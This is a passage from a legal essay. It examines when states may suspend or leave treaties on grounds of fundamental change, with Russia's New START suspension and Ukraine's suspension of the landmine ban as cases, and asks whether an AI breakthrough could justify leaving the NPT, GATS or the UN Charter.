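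- Ecuador's Constitutional Court held in 2010 that the country's new constitution was a fundamental change that justified ending an investment treaty with Chile.
- In March 2019 Britain's attorney general told Parliament that a sovereign state may leave a treaty that is no longer compatible with its fundamental interests. The subject was the Northern Ireland arrangements in the Brexit agreement.

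These four cases show how governments talk, but they are weak evidence of the law. Ecuador's president eventually ended the treaty through its withdrawal clause. The British remark came in a political debate, and Denmark was preparing for a crisis that had not happened. Only Russia suspended a treaty on this ground. The United States answered that continuing the plutonium agreement was in both countries' interest, so it disputed Russia's account of the facts more than its legal theory.

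Kulaga's example of Poland fits the theory even less well. In 2001 Poland cited its new constitution as a fundamental change of circumstances to end seven treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation with communist or formerly communist states. Cambodia and Mongolia agreed, Cuba said its treaty had ended for other reasons, and the others did not object. No state's survival depended on these treaties, and the plea worked because the other parties did not mind, as in 1941.

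On the objective reading, which Kulaga prefers, danger to a state may help show that a change was fundamental, but the state must still meet the other conditions. A court would ask what circumstances the treaty was based on and how its obligations have changed. On the vital-interests reading, it would ask mainly what has happened to the state. If each government could answer that for itself, a treaty would bind only the governments that still found it useful. Kulaga adds that states could also use vital interests to narrow the doctrine. The Byelorussian delegate in Vienna proposed roughly this in 1968, suggesting that the plea be available only when performance was completely impossible or conflicted with a state's most vital interests.

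Russia suspended New START after Kulaga's paper came out, and the suspension partly supports the paper. The Foreign Ministry wrote at length about threats to Russia's security. But it also cited the preamble to argue that trust had been a basis of the treaty, which it would not have needed to do if a threat to Russia had been enough to justify the suspension.

"Extraordinary events" clauses are further evidence for the objective reading. They let a state leave when it decides that its supreme interests are at risk, which is almost exactly the right it would have under the vital-interests theory, but they require it to give notice and explain itself. Governments would have had little reason to negotiate such clauses if general law already let them leave at once.

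### Why plead when there is a withdrawal clause?

A state with a withdrawal clause like this rarely needs Article 62. To leave the ABM Treaty, the United States only had to make its decision, explain it and give six months' notice. It did not have to prove that anything was unforeseen or that its obligations had been transformed. Russia could have used a similar clause to leave New START by the end of May 2023.

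A government in a hurry may still prefer to plead a fundamental change of circumstances, because it can claim that the plea takes effect immediately. Roosevelt gained this advantage in 1941, when the alternative was to give a year's notice. The need for speed explains less about Russia, which had already kept inspectors out for months and had to give only three months' notice.

Russia had more to gain from a partial suspension than from withdrawal. Withdrawal would have ended the whole treaty and freed the United States to deploy more warheads. Suspension let Russia stop the inspections and data exchanges while both countries stayed under the limits. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) cites an estimate that if both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity, their strategic arsenals would roughly double and the United States would have more deployable strategic warheads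 than Russia.

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that pleads changed circumstances must normally apply the plea to the whole treaty, not just part of it like this. It can single out particular clauses only if the plea concerns those clauses alone, they can be separated from the rest, and they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent. The last condition is difficult to meet here, because the United States would hardly have accepted limits that it could not check. Article 60, by contrast, allows a state to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part" after a material breach, which may be why the ministry ended its list of complaints with a finding of American breach.

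A state can also use the plea to shift the blame to its partner. A state that withdraws can criticize its partner in the notice, but it is still the one that ended the treaty. Russia said that it was not leaving and that the United States could revive the treaty. According to Bugos, Putin's conditions were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms control talks. Heather Williams, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought Russia had probably tried, without success, to use the treaty as leverage over the war.

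## Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban

In July 2025 Ukraine suspended the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because Russia had never joined it and was using such mines on a huge scale. Ukraine cited a war on its own soil, whereas Roosevelt and the European Community had cited wars in which they were not fighting. The convention was also written with war in mind.

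### A ban without the great powers

Parties to the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They may not make reservations, which are exceptions a state claims when it joins a treaty.

According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits by the mid-1990s, because they required every state's agreement and the states that used mines most refused. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to sign a treaty banning them completely. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

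Ukraine signed the Ottawa Convention in 1999, ratified it in 2005 and became a party in June 2006. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks, but cut them from 6.4 million mines in 2006 to about 3.4 million in 2020, mostly after Russia first attacked it in 2014. In 2016 and 2018 it told the UN that aggression by a state outside the treaty was creating problems that needed a solution. Nobody reacted, according to *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025) by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, officers in the legal department of Ukraine's defence ministry.

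### Why Ukraine could not simply leave

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty. Article 20 allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice, with a full explanation of its reasons. But under Article 20(3), a state engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over, so withdrawing would not have freed Ukraine to use mines during the war.

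Five of Russia's other neighbours could use the withdrawal clause because they were at peace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. They too said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. The clause required them to explain their reasons, but not to prove that the change met the conditions of Article 62. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026.

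Article 20(3) therefore gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave early, because its withdrawal must take effect before the fighting starts. In his Lieber Institute article on the suspension, Robert Kolb worries that the restriction may also discourage states from joining such treaties.

Ukraine's Foreign Ministry looked for another way out of the landmine ban and chose suspension. A bill reached parliament in July and passed on the 15th, with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it. Zelenskyy signed it the same day, and it took effect on 17 July. Zavorotko and Plotnikov report that the law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The bill's explanatory note said that suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat had passed, and that Ukraine meant to comply again afterwards.

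On 18 July Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records. The notice, published as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence. In it, Ukraine says that it has decided to suspend the treaty "as of July 17, 2025", in accordance with the Vienna Convention, but cites no article and gives no reasons. Kolb believes that Ukraine did invoke Article 62 and that the UN, "for obscure reasons", has not addressed that part of Ukraine's argument. A simpler explanation is that Ukraine put the argument in its domestic law and left it out of the notice.

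Kolb considers whether Ukraine had any alternative to Article 62. A state that may withdraw from a treaty can arguably take the smaller step of suspending it, but the suspension would be subject to the same delay as a withdrawal and begin only when the war ended, which is when Ukraine says it wants to start complying again. The other parties had not consented to a suspension, and Russia could not commit a material breach of a treaty it had never joined. Obeying the ban was also not impossible for Ukraine, however damaging it might be.

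### An opponent outside the treaty

Ukraine had joined the landmine ban but Russia had not, which put Ukraine at a military disadvantage during the war. A state that kept to an AI treaty could make the same complaint if a developer outside the treaty advanced faster.

The Foreign Ministry made the argument on the day of the decree, in a statement reported in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025). It said that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", and that these circumstances had not existed when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty and could not have been foreseen. It added that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence.

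Russia's absence from the treaty is not a change of circumstances, because Russia was already outside it when Ukraine signed and ratified. The treaty's founders had deliberately gone ahead without the main users of mines. The change was Russia's attack, so Ukraine has to show that peace with Russia was an essential basis of consent to the treaty.

Ukraine's argument relies on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty “Suspension”* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School’s International Human Rights Clinic, 2025), which examines the bill, reports that Ukraine says it was relying on this promise when it joined the treaty and so could not foresee a war with Russia. That may well explain why Ukraine was willing to give up its mines. But as Iceland's case showed, the parties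 must have shared the basis for the treaty. Peace between Russia and Ukraine can hardly have been the reason Peru or New Zealand banned mines. On Roberto Ago's test, most parties would presumably have made the same treaty even if they had known about the war.

Kolb suggests that Ukraine may have consented to the ban on the implied condition that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against a non-party willing to use mines. Such a condition is close to the unwritten clause that the International Law Commission abandoned.

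Ukraine's delay is another difficulty, because it stayed in the treaty for eleven years after Russia broke its promise in 2014. Its warnings in 2016 and 2018 are a good answer to any charge that it kept silent, but they also suggest that it still considered itself bound. Ukraine can reply that the full-scale invasion of 2022 was a far larger change.

Ukraine also has to show that the war radically transformed its obligations. An army at peace loses little by not laying mines, but by Ukraine's account, the ban was causing it to lose territory and lives in 2025. That burden is much heavier, and it fits the ICJ's 1973 test better than Roosevelt's complaint about tankers did. However, a promise never to *use* a weapon matters mainly in war, so Ukraine had accepted this burden when it joined the treaty.

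Other parts of Ukraine's plea are stronger. Unlike Russia in 2023, Ukraine had not caused the change by its own breach. The ICJ rejected Hungary's plea partly because the Danube treaty had clauses for adapting to change, whereas the Ottawa Convention offered Ukraine little help with an aggressor that was not a party to it. Ukraine's survival was also in danger, which might have been enough under the older vital-interests view, though not under Article 62.

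The right of self-defence doesn't supply the missing legal basis for Ukraine's suspension. A state under attack may fight back, but that doesn't entitle it to use every weapon. The preamble to the Ottawa Convention bases the ban on the principle that the right to choose methods of warfare "is not unlimited".

### Can a state plead a war against a treaty made for war?

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that Article 62 cannot help Ukraine. They start with the words "under any circumstances", which the negotiators took from the Chemical Weapons Convention and which cover war as well as peace. They say Ukraine could have foreseen that it might fight a war, even if it may not have imagined one on this scale.

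On Kolb's reading of Article 62, the fact that Ukraine could have foreseen a war isn't enough to rule out a claim. But Article 20(3) of the landmine treaty shows that the negotiators did consider a party that wants to leave during a war, and decided that it must wait until the war ends. Under Schwelb's distinction between specific and vague clauses, this one is specific. It makes no exception for a war against a state outside the treaty, although the negotiators knew that major military powers might stay out.

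Even Zavorotko and Plotnikov accept much of this. They mention Roosevelt's suspension of the Load Lines Convention but think it "hardly applies" to a treaty meant for armed conflict, so Ukraine needs to show something much more fundamental than another war. They cite the failure of the Budapest Memorandum and Ukraine's claim that Russia's leaders intend to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. They say only that the argument deserves to be heard, not whether these changes meet the conditions of Article 62.

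Human Rights Watch and the clinic also rely on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which says that the Convention does not settle how the outbreak of hostilities between states affects treaties. A standard commentary concludes that such an outbreak falls outside Article 62, although it would otherwise be an excellent example of a fundamental change. If so, Ukraine has a serious problem, because its notice relied on the Vienna Convention alone.

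But Article 73 probably has less effect than they suggest. It does not forbid the plea in wartime, and customary law still applies to questions the Vienna Convention leaves open. Kolb notes that war was traditionally an important trigger for *rebus sic stantibus*.

Kolb adds that this tradition does not extend to treaties on the conduct of war, because states make them to apply during war. He sees the Ottawa Convention as mainly a disarmament treaty and only partly a treaty on the conduct of war. So a war perhaps cannot release a party from the ban on using mines, but might still affect its other obligations, such as the bans on making and storing them. That would not help Ukraine much, because it wants to lay mines.

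Kolb concludes that the plea is arguable but "quite uncertain", and that it cannot take effect at once or by Ukraine's decision alone. Ukraine is a party to the Vienna Convention, so Article 65 and its usual three-month wait applied. Even under customary law, Kolb says, Ukraine had a duty to consult the other parties. Ukraine gave notice the day after its suspension began, whereas Hungary had given notice six days ahead.

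If Kolb is right, Ukraine could start again by giving its reasons, waiting and consulting the other parties, and might conceivably succeed. Human Rights Watch and the clinic's view implies that the plea would fail whatever procedure Ukraine followed. Their conclusion is more convincing, mainly because the parties wrote Article 20(3) for this very situation, and a general rule about changes they did not foresee is a poor basis for avoiding it.

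### How the other parties responded

Human Rights Watch and the clinic urged governments to object by 17 October 2025, while the three months were still running. Three did so on the last day, and others followed. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the meeting that the parties held in Geneva that December, lists these responses:

| State | Date in 2025 | Response |
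|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Switzerland | 17 October | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |
| Norway | 20 October | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |
| France | 20 October | Communication to the UN Secretariat |
| Australia, United Kingdom | 23 October | Statement |
| Ireland | 11 November | Letter informing the UN's disarmament chief of an objection sent directly to Ukraine |
| New Zealand | 25 November | Communication to the UN Secretary-General |
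| Colombia | 4 December | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |

Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* counts New Zealand's communication as a formal objection too. This makes little legal difference, because under Article 65 a single timely objection obliges the states concerned to seek a peaceful settlement.

In its objection, which Kolb quotes, Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines "in the strongest possible terms". But it called the suspension incompatible with the Ottawa Convention and the Vienna Convention, and said Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

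Ukraine did not attend the December meeting. Before it began, campaigners had asked governments, in PAX's *Joint statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty*, to state in the final report that the treaty does not permit suspension. The governments did so in paragraph 51, declaring that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so Ukraine's obligations continued. They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further within the treaty's framework, and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. They also regretted the five withdrawals, but described them as an exercise of national sovereignty under Article 20.

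Paragraph 51 relies on the Ottawa Convention itself. It does not mention Article 62, and the meeting did not rule on whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. This leaves open Ukraine's argument that the Convention has no rule on suspension and that the general law therefore applies.

Paragraph 51 can also be read more broadly, as an agreement among the parties that "never under any circumstances" rules out suspension on any ground. A later agreement of this kind about what a treaty means carries weight in interpreting it. Norwegian People's Aid takes something like this view, reporting that the parties reaffirmed that the obligations apply at all times, including in armed conflict. But the meeting gave no reasoning for the paragraph. Two months before the meeting, Zavorotko and Plotnikov had pointed out that such a meeting has no power to judge violations, and that Ukraine was unlikely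 to treat its opinion as authoritative after the parties had done so little about Russian aggression.

The rejection still matters a good deal. The suspensions of 1941 and 1991 met little opposition. Ukraine had widespread sympathy, but some of the governments that condemned Russia most strongly told Ukraine it remained bound by the treaty.

### Still a party in 2026

Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, and Global Rift counts 162 remaining parties. Lebanon, one of them, joined during a conflict on its own territory. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised this as a message that no exceptional circumstances can justify using mines. Lebanon's choice shows that a government can accept the ban during a conflict, but it doesn't show that Ukraine could hold its front without mines.

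The other parties continued to treat Ukraine as a party to the convention. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *IM26 Programme* (2026), for meetings in Geneva in June 2026, set aside time for Greece and Ukraine to report on the mine stocks they should have destroyed years earlier. Greece gave an update, but the official summary, the convention's *2026 Intersessional Meetings* (2026), does not list Ukraine among the speakers.

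Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) told delegates that Ukraine had not submitted its annual report either. It cited signs from several sources, including the social media accounts of Ukrainian military units, that people in Ukraine were making anti-personnel mines and that the armed forces were using them. It said the scale was unclear, but that such production and use would be clear and significant violations if confirmed. Some of the signs date from 2024, and the statement also raised allegations from 2022, which Ukraine had promised to investigate. Even a valid suspension would not excuse use before July 2025, because suspension is not retroactive.

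The parties scheduled their next full meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026, again in Geneva, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*. On the day it was due to open, the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called for condemning any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone and "under any circumstances". On 3 December, Global Rift reported that Ukraine still regarded the treaty as suspended for the duration of the war.

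## An AI breakthrough and treaties written before it

Ukraine's plea is weak mainly because the negotiators of the landmine ban foresaw war. A state that pleads an AI breakthrough has an advantage here, since hardly anyone who negotiated the treaties now in force foresaw advanced AI. It must still meet the other conditions of Article 62 for each treaty it wants to leave. No court has applied the article to AI, so any conclusion about such a plea has to be inferred from cases about fisheries, dams and trade.

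In *International Law Does Not Compute*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that new technology affects the law in two ways: it can create new things or let people act in new ways, and it can change what people value or have reason to do. The distinction helps in applying Article 62, which requires a radical change in what a party still has to do. A technology that lets foreigners do something new under an old promise may change what the promise requires, but one that only makes the promise less attractive usually won't.

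### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might remove this capability in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. AI could help an attacker destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles.

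Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the possible result a "transparent ocean", and adds that AI might expose mobile launchers on land or produce a decisive missile defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers that feared for their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert.

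In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, the most detailed recent study of submarines, Sanchez (2026) finds that AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, is the only technology in this debate that can improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the defender can respond cheaply, with netting over roads or underwater speakers that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker can't rehearse the strike, and a single submarine that escapes might carry as many as 200 warheads.

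In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that the obstacle has always been cost rather than physics. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the leading state's military hardware costs tenfold. That state could then afford satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow the submarines the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

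Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a tenfold saving would only make their costs equal. Defence becomes the cheap side in that example when an interceptor costs $100,000, which requires a hundredfold saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, research and overheads make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts, which Pimpale expects but can't yet show.

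On this evidence, submarines are unlikely to become trackable in the next few years. I trust forecasts for several decades ahead less, given how quickly AI is improving, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the answer. AI might also help the defender. NTI (2025) lists more reliable warning of attacks and more resilient deterrence among AI's possible benefits.

Article 62 applies to a change that has already occurred, so a government could not use it to leave a treaty merely because it expected its submarines to become detectable. Even after they became detectable, the government would have trouble proving it. It would have to say publicly that its deterrent no longer worked, and its rival would be unlikely to explain how it was finding the submarines.

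### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. The other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The superpowers had second-strike forces in 1968, so the circumstance existed when the treaty was made, and losing it would be a fundamental change. Whether the parties foresaw the change is less clear. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on missiles and missile defences. The treaty's two main sponsors evidently knew that better defences could upset deterrence, even if they never imagined that AI would provide them. The Danube judgment suggests that knowing about this kind of change may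 be enough to rule out the plea.

The plea has more trouble meeting the requirement that the changed circumstances had been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The preamble to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives two reasons for the treaty, the devastation a nuclear war would cause and the belief that the spread of nuclear weapons would increase the danger of one. If AI made these weapons easy to destroy in a surprise attack, governments would have even more reason to limit the number of states that had them. By Roberto Ago's test, most parties would still have made the same treaty.

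The Soviet Union also stayed in the NPT while its deterrent was less secure than many people thought. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the United States could never have found them all, so the Soviet case is only weak evidence of how a state would respond to a complete loss of its second-strike capability.

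An American ally would have a better argument than a nuclear power. Countries such as Germany and Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons while relying on American ones for protection. If a rival's AI could disarm the United States, these allies could argue that they had lost the protection they relied on when they made that promise. But the ICJ looks for a basis that the parties shared, and countries such as Mexico and Ireland did not join the NPT to preserve American protection of its allies.

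The ally's obligation not to build a bomb would not change either, though going without one would have become more dangerous. Under the burden test from Iceland's case, the ally could argue that this danger makes the promise essentially different. I doubt a court would agree, because the ICJ asked about the burden of performing the obligation, and refraining from building a bomb takes no more effort than before. A nuclear power's promise not to transfer weapons would be no harder to keep. Its promise to negotiate on disarmament would be more awkward, but it could still negotiate while asking for limits on the AI that threatened it.

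A plea to leave the NPT on this ground would therefore probably fail on the last two conditions. A party also has little need for it, because the treaty's "extraordinary events" clause allows withdrawal on three months' notice.

A treaty that capped the number of warheads would give a state a stronger case for leaving. Suppose a state may deploy 1,000 warheads and keeps 400 of them on submarines at sea. While the submarines are hidden, the state would still have at least 400 warheads after a surprise attack. If a rival can find all the submarines, the state might have none left under the same cap. Negotiators may well have chosen the number on the assumption that the submarines were safe, so it would be easier to show that this assumption was an essential basis of the state's consent. The state could also argue that it had agreed only to limit its deterrent, and that keeping to the cap now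 meant giving it up. But New START, which set such a cap, has expired.

The leading AI state might also be unable to invoke a change of circumstances if it made a rival's forces vulnerable by breaking into the rival's command networks. The intrusion might violate the rival's sovereignty, and a state cannot rely on a change produced by its own breach.

### Trade in services

Radical transformation is usually the hardest condition to meet, and a state has its best argument for it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that has applied since 1995. Each member has a schedule that lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers. A member that writes "none" beside market access for services supplied across the border promises not to limit the number of suppliers or the amount they sell.

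In a country that wrote "none" for accounting in 1994, foreign firms might then have served a thousand businesses by post and telephone, because each client took many hours of an accountant's time. If a foreign AI system can now serve all of the country's million businesses for a few dollars each, the country may have to admit a thousand times as much foreign accounting. The same could happen with legal advice or medical diagnosis.

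The test under Article 62 is whether the *extent* of the obligations has radically changed, and here it arguably has. The other side would answer that the country promised only not to limit how much accounting it admits, and that this obligation has not changed. Both descriptions are accurate, but a court that looked at what the promise now requires the country to accept might prefer the first. It might do the same for a country that had promised to let foreign trawlers fish without limit.

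The WTO's judges have read old commitments to cover new technology. In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua complained that American laws kept its online casinos out. The United States said it had never meant its commitment on "other recreational services (except sporting)" to include gambling, but the judges ruled that it did. The panel that first heard the case said that a cross-border commitment covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the country's schedule of commitments excludes some. The Appellate Body agreed that a complete ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero.

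In *China–Audiovisuals* (2009), China argued that its commitment on "sound recording distribution services" covered discs and tapes but not music sent over the internet. The Appellate Body disagreed because the terms were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". By the same reasoning, "accounting services" would probably include accounting done by AI.

These rulings help the country in one way, because they make its obligation larger. But they rest on the assumption that members who used general words in a treaty with no end date accepted that those words would cover new things. A country that accepted such growth will find it hard to say that the absence of growth was an essential basis of its consent. It could still argue that a move from discs to downloads is ordinary growth, while a system that can replace a whole profession is a different kind of change. This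 is its best argument, but no WTO ruling has tested it.

The schedules also contain evidence that negotiators thought about future technology. If nobody could yet supply a service across a border, a member could write "unbound" with a note that supply was not technically feasible, as many did for hospital services. Under the WTO's guidelines, that entry meant the member had promised nothing even if the service later became possible. A member that wrote "none" for accounting chose not to protect itself this way, although it may have seen no need to in 1994.

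The country would say that an essential basis of consent in 1994 was everyone's assumption that professional work would take professionals' time. That assumption was at least shared, unlike the German or Japanese reasons for joining the NPT. But the GATS is meant to expand trade in services, and exporters would say that it was doing so. Ago's test is awkward to apply here, because members would probably have made the same treaty but with more cautious schedules. That suggests changing the one commitment and leaving the rest of the treaty alone.

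Article XXI of the GATS lets a member withdraw or change a commitment three years after it takes effect. The member must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with the members affected, usually by opening some other service. If they can't agree, an affected member may go to arbitration. In 2007 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling, and it agreed on compensation with the European Union, Canada and Japan, among others.

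The country may not need to go that far. The GATS lets it require qualifications and licences, so it could insist that a licensed accountant take responsibility for each audit, as long as the rule was not a disguised quota. The GATS also contains exceptions for public health and public morals. The United States relied on the public morals exception in *US–Gambling*, but failed partly because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

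A government might prefer the general plea because Article XXI requires compensation. If AI had multiplied foreign sales of accounting services a thousandfold, the exporting state would want compensation for the larger trade. The importing country would then have to compensate it for a change the importing country says it never accepted. It is hard to predict how an arbitrator would value such a commitment. In the separate arbitration over Antigua's right to retaliate, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year and was allowed $21 million.

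A heavy burden does not excuse a state from following the procedure. As André Gros argued in the International Law Commission's debate, states must use a treaty's own remedy for economic change where it has one. The services plea comes closer to satisfying Article 62 than the nuclear one, because AI could change how much a country has to admit. It would probably still fail, because members can guard against new technology in their schedules and can later modify or withdraw their commitments under Article XXI.

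### The UN Charter and the laws of war

The UN Charter of 1945 gave five victorious powers permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. A state that leads in AI might argue that the Charter rested on a balance of power that no longer exists, and that the state is no longer bound by the ban on force in Article 2(4).

A state that had fallen behind might want the same freedom. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that some leaders may turn to preventive action if a rival seems about to gain a "strategic monopoly". It notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

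The UN Charter has already been through a similar change. Delegates signed it on 26 June 1945, less than three weeks before the first nuclear test, and hardly any of them knew about the bomb. For the next four years the United States was the only nuclear power. Most of the parties had not foreseen this huge change in military power, but governments went on treating the Charter as binding.

John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation and later became secretary of state, said in 1953 that the Charter was a "pre-atomic age" document, obsolete before it came into force. But he thought that delegates who had known about the bomb would have written stronger rules on disarmament. His view almost directly answers Ago's test, because it implies that the delegates would have wanted the treaty even more. An AI monopoly might last longer or give its owner more power than the bomb did, but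 it would strengthen the case for a ban on force in the same way.

The plea also fails because the change would not radically transform the state's obligations. The ban on force would require the same of the strongest state as it did in 1945. That state gives up more than others by not attacking, because it would win, but the ban is meant mainly for states that could win.

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. At the 1945 conference, governments recorded that they did not intend to force a member to stay if it felt compelled to leave by exceptional circumstances. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving, but returned in 1966, and the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation. A leading AI state might therefore be able to leave the UN without invoking Article 62.

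A state that left a treaty that bans force would gain very little freedom to use force. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty must still perform any duty in it that also binds the state independently of the treaty. *Antisatellite Weapons and International Law* notes that treaties with many parties often lead to parallel rules of customary law. The ban on force is the clearest example. Governments have repeated it in many other texts, including the preamble to the NPT (reprinted in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010)).

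In 1986, for example, the ICJ could not apply the UN Charter in Nicaragua's case against the United States because of an American reservation. It applied the customary ban on force instead and found that the United States had violated it.

Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as peremptory, meaning that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. Only a new peremptory rule could change it, and a government with a large lead in AI could not create one alone.

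The same is true of the main laws of war. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 let a party leave on a year's notice, but a party at war stays bound until peace has been made and the people the Conventions protect have gone home. The Conventions protect prisoners and civilians however lopsided the war is, and were never based on military equality. Their parties also expected weapons to change. A 1977 protocol requires its parties to check whether any new weapon would break the law, and the ICJ said in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including "those of the future".

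How much a state would escape by leaving varies greatly between treaties:

| Treaty | Main duties that would end | Main duties that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Paying dues and carrying out Security Council decisions | The ban on force |
| Geneva Conventions | Some detailed rules, such as those on prisoners' pay | The core protection of the wounded, prisoners and civilians |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, and probably the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | Limits on using any weapon under the laws of war |
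| GATS | Market-access commitments | None of much importance |

A permanent member of the Security Council that left the UN would also lose its veto. If the leading AI state did this, it would give up its best legal protection against the other powers and still be bound by the rule it wanted to escape.

Article 43 does not settle what the customary rule permits. A government could remain a party to the Charter and argue that destroying a rival's data centres was self-defence against an AI system that might soon disarm it. Most states reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. A leading or a frightened state would gain more from that argument than from Article 62.

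### Changing a treaty without leaving it

The parties to an outdated treaty can often keep it useful by interpreting it differently. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, explains that courts may give a general term its present meaning, especially in a treaty meant to last. The ICJ used this method, called evolutionary interpretation, in 2009. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use a river for "commerce", and the Court held that the term now included carrying tourists.

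Evolutionary interpretation often expands the obligations of a state that wants relief from them. It brought online casinos and downloads within older treaty commitments, and it would probably do the same with AI accountants. Binder describes other methods that favour the burdened state. A court can read the state's obligations narrowly, though Binder sees little room for this in treaties that protect the international community as a whole, such as those on human rights or the environment. The NPT and the laws of war arguably belong in this group too. A court can also give the state some discretion in how it carries out its obligations, as the European Court of Human Rights does, but only if the treaty's wording is open enough.

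Good faith sometimes permits a departure from a treaty's text. Russia took the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council, and the other members accepted this although Article 23 of the Charter still names the Soviet Union. Czechoslovakia had no such consent when it diverted the Danube, and the ICJ rejected Slovakia's later defense of the diversion as an "approximate application" of the 1977 treaty. A state that replaced the NPT's human inspectors with its own AI monitoring and defended this as an approximate application would have the same difficulty.

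Judges may interpret a treaty but not revise it, so they cannot add a limit on AI services that the parties never wrote. The parties would have to amend the treaty. *Treaty Stasis* points out that even a small technical fix is risky, since states may try to renegotiate everything else once a treaty is reopened. If only some parties accept an amendment, different rules apply between different states. Amending the UN Charter requires the approval of two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of those five could block a change that reflected its own decline.

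Climate treaties offer a more flexible model. The 1992 UN convention set up a framework and annual meetings, and governments add detail through later agreements. Binder thinks this is the only workable way to keep up with a fast-moving problem, but notes that it shifts decisions from parliaments to governments. It also requires governments to agree, and Binder describes how support for the stricter Kyoto Protocol faded before the looser Paris Agreement replaced it. The method suits AI's effect on trade better than its effect on deterrence, because trading partners can exchange concessions, while a state that could disarm its rivals would have little reason to bargain that advantage away.

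A treaty can also end through disuse, but only if the parties' conduct shows that they have all agreed to abandon it. One state cannot end a treaty this way by ignoring its obligations. The UN Charter still contains clauses on "enemy states", the countries that fought against the Allies in the Second World War, although the General Assembly declared these clauses obsolete in 1995.

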